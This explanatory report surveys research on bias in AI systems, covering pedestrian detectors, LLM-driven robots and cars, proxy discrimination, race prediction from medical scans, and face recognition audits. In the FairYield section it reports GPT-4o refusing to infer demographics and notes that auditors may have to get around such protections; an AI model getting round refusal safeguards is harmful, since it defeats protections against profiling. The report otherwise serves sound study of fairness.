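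The final version and the 2019 study conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues used the 50% standard, at which Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no difference. With a loose box, a car still detects that somebody is there, although it might estimate the person's position less accurately. But the two studies are not independent, because both took their skin-tone comparisons from the same collection of American street images, and the numbers of labelled people in the later study match the earlier study's training set exactly. The evidence for a gap in misses is therefore weak, as is the evidence against one, especially at night or outside the United States.

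### Labels that record a bias

A model learns to reproduce its labels, including any mistakes the labellers made consistently. Suppose 5% of the people in each of two groups are carrying a weapon, but the labellers expect trouble from group B, so they mark 5% of group A and 10% of group B as armed. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will flag people in group B twice as often. If the engineers test it against more labels from the same labellers, it will appear to make no errors about either group. A military would have this problem if it trained a model on strike records in which officials had counted men of "military age" as combatants by default.

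The label can also be an action. In behaviour cloning, a common way of training robots, a model learns to predict what a human demonstrator would do in the same situation. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* that the method treats the demonstration as the correct answer. If engineers trained a car this way on recordings of ordinary driving, the correct answer at a crossing would be whatever the recorded driver did.

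*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins in which American drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians than for white ones. Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross. A car that copied those drivers accurately would reproduce the delay, and its developers would see only that the model agreed with its data. Yoldas and colleagues add that people who have to wait longer may grow impatient and take more risks.

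Labels can also distort a comparison even when the labellers aren't prejudiced. Wilson and colleagues noticed that the true boxes in their street images often included a pedestrian's umbrella or suitcase. In MS COCO, a collection of general photographs used to train many detectors, the person's box usually leaves such objects out. A detector that learned the MS COCO convention could draw a sensible box around a person with a suitcase and still fail the strict test. If one group carried more luggage in the images, that group would seem harder to detect. The same detector design had a gap of 9.5 points on the strict test after training on MS COCO and 6.3 points after training on the street images. The drop fits this explanation, but other differences between the two collections could also have caused it.

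### A garment that seems to signal a threat

Spurious correlation can occur even when every label is correct and no group is short of examples. Suppose that a military trains a model on equal numbers of "threat" and "non-threat" images. A certain garment appears in 80% of the threat images and 10% of the others, perhaps because most of the threat images come from one region. The probability that a training image with the garment shows a threat is

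(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%.

A model that used only the garment would classify 85% of the training images correctly, so relying on the garment would greatly reduce the loss.

The military then uses the model in a town where 60% of everyone wears the garment, whether or not they are a threat, and one person in 1,000 is a threat. The probability that a wearer is a threat is now

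(0.6 × 0.001) / (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.999) = 0.1%,

which is the same as for anybody else in the town. The garment carries no information there, but the model still reacts to it as it did in training. Among 100,000 people, the garment-only model would flag 60,000, of whom 60 were threats, and would miss the other 40 threats.

A realistic model would combine the garment with other evidence, which would make the effect harder to see. In the training data, 80% of threats and 10% of non-threats wear the garment, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a threat by 8, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Two people whose behaviour alone would give them a score of 0.30 (odds of 3 to 7) can then get very different results. If the behaviour and the garment are otherwise unrelated, the person wearing the garment scores 0.77 and the other scores 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5,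 the system selects only the first, although both behaved the same way. The garment has become a targeting feature although nobody put it in the target profile. If mostly one religious community wears it, it is also a proxy for religion.

More images from the same sources would not help, since they would show the same 80% and 10%. Correcting the model for the rarity of threats isn't enough either. If the engineers replace the training set's even odds with the true odds of 1 to 999, a person scores about 0.8% with the garment and 0.02% without it when the model has no other information about them. Both scores are low, but the wearer's is still about 36 times as high. If the system then passes its highest scores to an operator, almost all of them will belong to wearers.

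The engineers could remove the correlation by collecting training images in which the garment was equally common among threats and non-threats, but they would first have to know that the garment was a problem. Testing the model on images held back from the same collection would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the correlation would hold in those images too and the model would score well.

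### Stereotypes that come with a pretrained model

Engineers may also inherit a correlation from data they have never seen. OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on captioned images from the internet. Like the model behind Verkada's camera search, CLIP scores how well a phrase fits a picture. Several research groups have built it into robots so that users can give instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI did not release the training images, so these groups could not check what CLIP had learned from.

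Hundt and colleagues audited one of these robots, an arm that packs objects into a box. Its designers had trained it to handle tabletop objects and left CLIP unchanged, so any stereotypes about people most likely came from CLIP. The audit was done entirely in simulation. In each trial, the robot faced two blocks covered with passport-style photographs and received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Other commands used words such as "criminal", racial slurs or colour names. The photographs came from a database of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex.

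Over 1.3 million trials, the robot packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40% of the time. It packed white faces more often than Asian, Black or Latino ones, and Black women less often than white women or Black men. According to *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), the robot in the same experiment also chose women less often than men as "doctors", and Black people less often than others as "human".

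Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a "malignant stereotype", and with so many trials even a very small difference is significant. A lower packing rate for women across all commands could also mean that the robot recognised women's faces less well, which is a different fault from associating women with a particular role. The "doctor" result is better evidence of a stereotype. Hundt and colleagues also object to the task itself, because a photograph of a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal. They think the robot should refuse, and by their measure a switched-off robot would have done better than the one they tested.

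Azeem and colleagues tested a published method for controlling robots in which a language model assigns a probability to each available action and the robot picks the most likely one. One prompt described a security patrol officer who judges people as low, medium or high risk, and ended with a person such as "a Muslim person". Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high" a probability of at least 0.7 when the person was Muslim, Palestinian or Middle Eastern, and at least 0.5 when the person was Jewish, Black or deaf. The average was about 0.4, and the lowest values were for Japanese, British and European people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "high" almost no probability for nearly everyone, but about 0.5 for an Iraqi.

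Other answers don't fit a simple pattern of prejudice against minorities. When Azeem and colleagues asked what expression a robot's face should show, Mistral chose disgust for Muslims and Jews, but also for Christians. Mistral and GPT-3.5 both tended to give white and able-bodied people low priority for rescue. Wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person would have a dirty room, but not that a "Romani" person would, although the words refer to the same people. The models' answers seem to reflect the contexts in which each word appeared in their training text, rather than a consistent view of any group.

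The text prompts named the attribute outright. Azeem and colleagues assumed that a real robot might get such a description from a conversation or a vision model, but did not test how often that happens. Both language models are several generations old, so the exact probabilities are weak evidence about current products.

### A driving test for language models

Yoldas and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on a more specific decision, whether a car should stop for a pedestrian. Their benchmark, FairYield, starts from 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian, drawn from three collections. They chose 3,346 images in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame, and had a vision-language model describe each scene in up to five sentences. They discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157. They then made copies of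 each description that differed only in the pedestrian's stated sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth. In this counterfactual test, a consistent change in a model's answer must come from the added words.

Three of the four language models, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-4o, stopped in almost every scene. The fourth, Qwen-3, had a median stop rate of about 70% and varied much more. It stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was unspecified. Its stop rates also differed significantly by religion, ethnicity and skin tone. GPT-4o stopped significantly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, but the differences were around half a percentage point. With so many pairs of groups to compare, some differences that small would look significant by chance.

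Disability had the most consistent effect. All four models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as paralysed than for others. Qwen-3 stopped in only 10% of scenes and Llama-3.1 in 95%, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability label. This might be prejudice or a flaw in the test. It is contradictory for a paralysed person to start walking across the road, and a model could resolve the contradiction by predicting that the person won't cross. The result for women is harder to explain this way, because being female doesn't make crossing less likely.

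Photographs that differ only in the pedestrian are hard to find, so for the images Yoldas and colleagues used a different method, which they call a self-consistency test. They asked each vision-language model whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether stopping was necessary and sufficient for a safe crossing. They kept the images for which the model answered yes to both. In separate questions, they then asked the model whether the car should stop and had it classify the pedestrian by sex, skin tone, religion and other characteristics. A consistent model would answer that the car should stop every time, whoever the pedestrian was.

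None of the models came close to that:

| Vision-language model | Median stop rate | A difference between groups, as the model guessed them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; white, Hispanic and East Asian 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Fair skin 7%, darkest skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | "Indian" 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

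The image test is much weaker than the text test. It compares different photographs, so a model that tended to guess "Indian" in crowded streets might stop more often for those pedestrians because of the crowd. Nobody recorded the pedestrians' actual characteristics, so the figures describe only how a model treats people it takes to be Black or Muslim. The low stop rates also call for caution, because a model that says stopping is necessary and then doesn't stop may not have understood the questions. Differences between groups in such answers are hard to interpret. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene and the models' limited reasoning may have affected the results.

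GPT-4o is missing from the table because it refused to guess people's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics from images. The refusal is a sensible protection against profiling, but the audit depended on those guesses, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave the model out. They point out that auditors may have to get around such protections. Having people label the images instead would avoid the refusals, but labelling all 23,812 would take a lot of work.

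The title of their paper suggests that language models inherit the bias of human drivers. One result resembles that bias, with Qwen-2.5-VL stopping least often for people it classified as having the darkest skin. But the same model stopped more often for "brown" than for "medium" skin, and SPHINX favoured Black pedestrians over white ones. These percentages are also not comparable with the 32% longer wait in the American study, which measured time at a real crossing. The text test gives good evidence that a description of a person can change a model's decision, but the evidence that the models learned this from human driving is weak.

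No test so far shows that such models decide when cars on the road give way. Apart from GPT-4o, the models in FairYield were small enough that a car might be able to run them on board, and they answered questions about text and still images. During FairYield's preparation, however, the vision-language model that described the scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although nobody had asked it to. If another model then used the description to decide whether to stop, as in some research systems, it would receive the pedestrian's gender along with the information about traffic. FairYield's models tended to stop more often when the description didn't include personal characteristics, so removing them before the decision is an obvious thing to try.

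### Clothing and religion

Almost none of this research measures the effect of religious dress. The pedestrian studies cover age, sex, skin tone and posture. Li and colleagues say researchers still need images labelled for religion and disability. Religion would be difficult to label because an annotator would have to infer it from clothing or apparent ethnicity.

The robot studies come closer to testing religion, but they don't isolate the effect of dress. Hundt and colleagues included "Christian" and "Muslim" among their commands, but the database didn't record anyone's religion, and everyone in it wore the same grey shirt. The experiment can show which races and sexes the robot associated with "Muslim", but not how it would respond to a headscarf. Azeem and colleagues, and the text part of FairYield, tested the word "Muslim", which a camera doesn't supply directly. In the image part of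 FairYield, the models had to guess each pedestrian's religion. They may have relied on dress, skin tone or the surroundings, but the test doesn't show which.

Detectors might miss people in long religious robes or skirts more often, because these hide the outline of the legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or an ankle, raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A headscarf would therefore perhaps make less difference than a robe. But the hidden joints in that study were behind cars, other people or the pedestrian's own body, and a robe is still visible as part of the person, so the comparison may not hold. Crash-test organisations could check by repeating their existing braking tests with dummies in robes and headscarves.

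## Why does deleting the attribute not end the discrimination?

Deleting a protected attribute is generally not enough to fix a biased model, because other features can carry the same information, according to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025). Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. Examples include dropping the "religion" column from the data or cutting a pedestrian's gender out of a scene description before another model reads it.

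In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) deleted gender from about 48,000 records of people's circumstances and incomes, then trained a decision tree to predict who earned enough to get a loan. The tree's first test was relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

### How weak clues add up

An engineer who finds a column containing "wife" can delete that too, but redundant encoding is harder to deal with when the information is spread over many features that each reveal very little. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork and colleagues, lists redundant encoding among the ways to discriminate while appearing blind to the attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly more common among American women than men.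 One visit is almost no evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history may contain hundreds of such clues.

Suppose that two groups are equally large and that a model has *n* independent features. Each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the averages differ by *d* standard deviations. The best possible guess about a person's group is then right with probability

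Φ(*d*√*n* / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If *d* is 0.2, one feature gives 54% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. With 25 features the accuracy is 69%, with 100 it is 84%, and with 400 it is 98%. Deleting ten of the 400 would lower it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Real features overlap, so the accuracy would grow more slowly, but an image embedding can easily contain hundreds of numbers.

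A model won't necessarily use this information. Using it can improve the model's predictions if group membership helps predict the labels in the training data, as it would if the labels recorded a prejudice. In that case, according to the textbook, a model trained without the attribute will use the redundant encoding and make essentially the same decisions.

### Gender in photographs of objects

Images make the problem worse because nobody has listed their features. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to name the objects in COCO photographs or the actions in imSitu photographs. They then trained another classifier, the "attacker", to use only a model's output scores to guess whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. The attacker was right 70.5% of the time for objects and 76.9% for actions, compared with 50% for random guessing, although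 the original models had never had to predict gender.

To test whether the explanation was that the photographs showed men and women with different things, Wang and colleagues discarded images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women. An attacker given only the correct labels then predicted gender little better than chance, with 53% accuracy for objects and 54% for actions. But when given the scores of a model trained on the balanced images, the attacker was still right 63% and 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are responsible. For instance, if children often appear in cooking scenes and more often with women, a model may learn to associate children with cooking, and balancing the number of men and women cooking won't prevent it.

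The comparison somewhat exaggerates what the model added, because the attacker saw only yes-or-no labels from the dataset but detailed scores from the model, which can carry more information. A revealing output also doesn't mean that anyone is treated worse. A model that correctly reports a handbag gives a clue to the owner's gender without harming them.

Hiding the people in the object photographs removed only part of the information the attacker used. Blacking out faces lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when everything inside each person's outline was blacked out, and to 64.0% when a whole rectangle around each person was. The rest must have come largely from the surroundings.

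### Race in medical scans

Models can infer gender from a photograph, as people usually can. They can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed they themselves could not do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not been trained on. They also predicted race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms (0.81).

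Gichoya and colleagues then tried to destroy the information:

| Change to the chest X-rays | Result |
|---|---|
| Resolution reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | AUC above 0.95 |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Resolution reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Still better than chance |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | In most cases, almost as good as the whole image |

The models still did well when the images were filtered to leave only fine detail and the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

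They also tested whether age, sex, disease and body build could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of all four factors 0.65. These results suggest that the models used something else, though nobody could identify it. However, a model trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed scored only 0.75, so disease may have contributed more than the other checks suggest.

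*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) presents the main challenge, using ultrasound videos of the heart from two hospital systems. Its models predicted sex well, but predicted race with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71 when trained at one hospital system and tested at the other. When Duffy and colleagues gave the white and non-white patients in the training data the same sex ratio, the AUC for race was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84 as they increased the share of men among the white patients and of women among the non-white patients. The model apparently detected sex and used it to predict race.

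This doesn't explain the X-ray results, because the known confounders there reached only 0.65 and the models worked across hospitals. But it does show that a model that appears to detect race may be detecting something else that correlates with race in one set of patients. A hospital's decisions could differ by race either way, but if the correlation is spurious, the effect may disappear or reverse elsewhere.

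Both studies trained models specifically to find race, so neither shows that a diagnostic model would pick it up by itself. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* comes closer to showing this. A model trained to predict race from mammograms had an AUC of 0.95, while models trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race had AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.83. Replacing learned features with hand-designed measurements may not solve the problem either. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found that such measurements of breast MRI scans also contained information about race, though this finding has several possible confounders.

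Whether diagnostic models use race is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues cite *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, in which models given only X-rays wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. They suggest that the ability to recognise race contributes to such gaps. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test the link, and the gaps could have another cause.

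### What sensors without colour reveal

An X-ray does not record skin colour, so the medical results suggest that replacing a machine's camera with another sensor may not stop it from distinguishing people by ethnicity or religion. Whether it does depends on which differences between people the new sensor can record.

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from surfaces. Bare skin is usually warmer than the outside of clothing, so a veil, a beard or a turban would change the pattern of warm and cool areas. A lidar records shape. If its beams are 0.1° apart, they land about 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and roughly 700 of them hit a person who is 170 centimetres tall and 50 wide. That should be enough to distinguish a long robe from trousers. At 100 metres the gaps are five times as wide and only about 30 beams hit the person, so the lidar might no longer distinguish the two.

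Radar probably reveals less about dress, because radio waves pass through most fabrics. But it can measure how fast different parts of the body move, and gait may give clues to age, sex or disability. These expectations are based on how the sensors work, so an auditor would need to test how well a trained model could use the signals on a real street.

Changing the sensor also leaves the machine with other information, such as its location, the time and the number of people gathered outside a building. Many cars combine lidar and radar with cameras, so removing colour from one input would achieve little if another still supplied it.

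### Religion and the garment rule

Religion is a special case because it can't be seen directly. A perception system usually has no religion field to delete, and its maker can truthfully say that it doesn't record anyone's beliefs. A camera can only respond to things associated with religion, such as head coverings, beards, and the places and times at which people gather. These signs are unreliable, since many believers wear nothing distinctive and a man may grow a beard for no religious reason.

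A proxy can still be very effective. Suppose that 200 of a district's 1,000 inhabitants belong to a religious minority, and that 70% of the minority and 5% of everyone else wear a certain garment. A machine flags anyone who wears it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Others | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The rule does not include religion, yet it flags 70% of the minority and 5% of everyone else. Of the 180 people it flags, 140 (78%) belong to the minority. If it were used to guess who belongs to the minority, it would be right for 900 of the 1,000 inhabitants.

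Banning the garment from the model's inputs would remove this proxy but leave others. Suppose that members of the minority are also five times as likely as others to be near a particular building at a particular hour. Even without any data on clothing, someone seen there at that hour has a 56% chance of belonging to the minority. If dress and location are otherwise unrelated, the chance is 95% for someone there who wears the garment and 28% for someone there who does not, compared with 7% for people without the garment in the district as a whole. Location would therefore help identify even members who had stopped wearing the garment to avoid attention.

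### Behaviour as a proxy

Behaviour can also stand in for a protected attribute. Bruun and Bo warned about treating prepaid phone cards or groups of armed men as signs of enemy activity. A profile based on these signs could in practice select migrant workers, or men at a hunt or a religious festival.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a loitering munition that searches for temporary command centres, an example the institute asked experts to consider at a workshop in 2025. Such a building may look like any other, so the system has to rely partly on how people move in and around it. If its training data include too few examples of local religious practice, it might mistake worship for enemy activity. A congregation arrives at regular times, stays inside for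 an hour and leaves together, and the staff of a headquarters might do the same. Although the weapon would be aimed at a building, the people inside would be in danger because of how they practised their religion.

Disability can affect behaviour too. SIPRI warns that a system with little data on people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments might interpret shouting or a failure to respond as hostile.

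The designers may not know which proxy they have created. They might choose "groups of men carrying weapons" as a feature, and the model might learn from its examples that such groups are more suspicious near a shrine or on a certain day of the week. Blanchard and Bruun note that a model can find patterns its developers are unlikely to notice, so it can reinforce stereotypes even after the developers remove sensitive characteristics from the data.

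### A formal test for proxy use

Almost everything in an image is correlated with some protected attribute, so a useful test must separate the features a system uses from those it only could use. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, a program makes proxy use of an attribute if some intermediate result inside it is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the final output.

They measure association as

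1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *X* is the intermediate result and *Z* is the attribute. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains when *Z* is known. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Influence is the probability that the output changes when one person's value of *X* is replaced with that of another person chosen at random, with everything else held fixed.

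For the garment rule, *X* is whether someone wears the garment and *Z* is whether they belong to the minority. The association is about 0.24. The influence is the probability that two random people differ in whether they wear the garment, which is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.30. A rule that used religion directly would have an association of 1 and an influence of 0.32. The garment rule therefore has almost as much influence as the rule that uses religion directly, but a much weaker association with religion.

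Whether it counts as proxy use depends on thresholds that somebody has to choose. An association threshold of 0.2 would catch it, but one of 0.3 would not. A very selective rule can also score low on this measure. Suppose only 10% of the minority, and nobody else, wore a particular turban. Everyone flagged for wearing it would belong to the minority, but the association would be only 0.06 because most members don't wear one. An auditor should also count how many of the people flagged belong to the minority.

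Datta and colleagues measured association in both directions because a model can receive inputs that predict an attribute without using that attribute. A street image may reveal a woman's religion because it shows her headscarf, but a car that uses the image only to detect that a person is ahead isn't using her religion. If a model failed whenever its inputs predicted the attribute, nearly every trained model would fail.

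Looking inside the program matters because its outputs can be misleading. Suppose a robot flags people who wear the garment while guards are on duty and everyone else while the guards are away. If half of each group passes in each period, the robot flags half of the minority and half of the others, so the overall rates show no difference. But the guards search only the people flagged while they are on duty, all of whom wear the garment. The definition covers this case because the program detects the garment as an intermediate result, and changing that result changes the output.

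The method has serious limits for perception systems, however. The auditor needs access to the program itself, and Datta and colleagues implemented their search only for decision trees, linear models and similar programs whose parts can be examined one by one. They left deep learning models to future work. Their search can also miss many different proxies that have little influence individually but a strong influence together. A large neural network may well encode religion this way, so finding no proxies would not rule it out.

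### When a proxy is also relevant

Even a confirmed proxy isn't always objectionable. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to decide which ones are. Their example is joblessness, which was associated with gender in their credit data, but which a lender might justify using to judge whether someone can repay a loan. They also wrote that American law did not treat voluntary features such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they were highly correlated with race. That reasoning would work poorly for religion, since a believer may choose to wear a headscarf because of her religion.

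Ignoring a relevant feature can also hurt the people that doing so was meant to protect. The textbook gives the example of medicines whose suitability sometimes depends on race through an underlying cause. Forcing prescriptions to be uncorrelated with race could then harm patients. Similarly, a car needs to recognise that a shape in a long robe is a person.

The difficult cases are those in which a relevant feature leads to adverse treatment. Suppose the garment is loose enough to hide a weapon, and a checkpoint operator gives this as the reason for flagging it. In the same district, 15% of the people who don't wear the garment wear long coats that could hide a weapon just as well. Counting these 9 members of the minority and 114 others, 149 members of the minority and 154 others wear loose clothing. Among these people, all of whom wear loose clothing, the garment rule flags 94% of the minority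 (140 of 149) and 26% of the others (40 of 154), a difference that loose clothing can't explain.

A rule that flagged all loose clothing would treat the two groups alike in this comparison, but it would still flag 75% of the minority overall and only 19% of everyone else. The operator would therefore have to show that loose clothing predicts weapons well enough to justify the burden. The case for the rule is weak if almost nobody in loose clothing is armed, or if a scanner could detect weapons directly.

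Choosing which people to compare can hide discrimination. The textbook describes an employer who demands more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less. Among people with equal education, the employer's decisions look fair. The checkpoint operator could likewise hide discrimination by comparing only people who wear the garment, since the rule flags all of them. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that a feature matters to the task before accepting it as the basis for comparison.

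## How is face recognition audited for bias, and what have the audits found?

A bias audit of face recognition compares a system's errors between groups of people, using photographs for which the auditor already knows the right answer. Face recognition is unusually easy to audit because the auditor can know whether two photographs show the same person, whereas nobody may ever find out whether a man in a drone's video was a threat.

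### One face against another, or against millions

In one-to-one matching, the system compares two photographs, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the picture in the passport. The system turns each face into an embedding, scores how similar the two embeddings are, and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold.

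In one-to-many search, the system compares one photograph, called the probe, with every image in a database and returns a list of candidates. If the person is in the database, the system can fail by leaving them out of the list. If the person isn't there, any candidate is wrong. The false positive identification rate is

(searches that return a candidate above the threshold) / (all searches),

counting only searches for people who are not in the database.

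A one-to-many search has far more chances to go wrong. If each comparison had an independent chance *f* of a false match, a search of *N* images would produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With *f* at one in a million, the probability is about 16% for 180,000 images and nearly 100% for 19 million. Real comparisons aren't independent, because some faces resemble many others, but a low error rate at a passport gate is still poor evidence that a police search will be accurate.

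### From Gender Shades to NIST

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this kind of audit widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018), although they tested software that classifies faces as male or female, a simpler task than recognition. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of the women overall, with error rates of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The product from the Chinese company Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, and IBM's misclassified 34.7%. None of the three products misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

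Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Publicity probably pushed the companies named in the first audit to improve, though they also knew what kind of test to prepare for.

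The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one tests on American police photographs, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. Many algorithms from China did not have the higher false positive rates for East Asian faces that were common among other algorithms, which suggests that the training data mattered. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

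NIST still publishes results for new algorithms, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities remained in the September 2026 update for one-to-one matching. *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists for a frequently repeated figure, that a top-performing system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This figure is harder to interpret because it compares two extreme groups, and a ratio alone doesn't show how often either group is wrongly matched. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be about one in 28,000, which might not matter at a passport gate but would matter a great deal in a search of millions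 of images.

### How the British police test worked

British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained at a police station, to identify suspects in images from security cameras, phones and social media. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The German company Cognitec supplies the software. The government paid for an independent test and published the results in December 2025 as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which is detailed enough to show each step of an audit.

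An auditor needs a claim that a test could disprove, such as "women and men who are not in the database are falsely matched equally often at a threshold of 0.8", rather than "the system is fair". The laboratory tested whether outcomes were "broadly equivalent" between groups. It would call the system equitable if there was no difference, if a difference was not statistically significant, or if a difference had no consequences for the people concerned. A system is more likely to meet the significance criterion in a smaller test, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. The laboratory recognised that a smaller group of volunteers would have made differences harder to detect.

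Then the auditor assembles labelled images. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The volunteers, aged 12 to 76, had stated their own ethnicity and gender. Each posed for custody-style pictures and for less formal ones indoors and outdoors, and all but one also took selfies, for a total of 3,914 photographs. The laboratory built the database by combining one custody-style picture of each volunteer with about 180,000 real custody images, which were divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men.

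The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's own picture was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513. This result does not measure false alarms, because without a threshold the software also returns somebody when the right person is absent.

The next step is to fix the threshold and apply it to everyone. The laboratory tried five thresholds. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. At 0.80 it found 99.0% of them, with false positives in 2.7% of the searches for people who weren't in the database. At 0.70 those figures were 99.8% and 32.6%. The laboratory chose 0.80 for its detailed comparison of false positives because differences at 0.85 were too small to test.

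The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the threshold they use. However, the Home Office says that at the police's setting, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that, so the figures for 0.80 are unlikely to exaggerate the problem by assuming a laxer setting than the police use.

### What the test found

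At a match threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The table shows how many false alarms to expect at these rates in 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Group | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 4 | 240 | 1,160 |
| Asian | 20 | 400 | 1,860 | 4,370 |
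| Black | 60 | 550 | 2,370 | 5,100 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 160 | 840 |
| White women | 0 | 10 | 320 | 1,490 |
| Black men | 0 | 40 | 620 | 2,680 |
| Black women | 120 | 990 | 3,850 | 7,160 |

At 0.80, nearly all the false alarms for Black volunteers were for women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white women was 0.1%, so the 3.8% rate for women overall averages over a large difference by ethnicity. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

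Lowering the threshold can make the bias seem smaller or larger, depending on how it is measured. At 0.80, Black volunteers had nearly 140 times as many false alarms as white volunteers, but at 0.70 they had only about four times as many. The absolute gap, however, grew from 546 extra false alarms per 10,000 searches to 3,940. Quoting only the ratio could make the lower threshold look fairer, although it would wrongly match far more Black people.

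The ratios at 0.80 are also fragile. The standard error for white volunteers (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result) was 0.04 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. A single false alarm would produce that result, and a second would have halved the ratio. The finding that Black women are falsely matched almost 100 times as often as white women, which newspapers reported, is fragile for the same reason. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval for Black women runs from about 4.8% to 15%, and even the lower end is far above the white rate.

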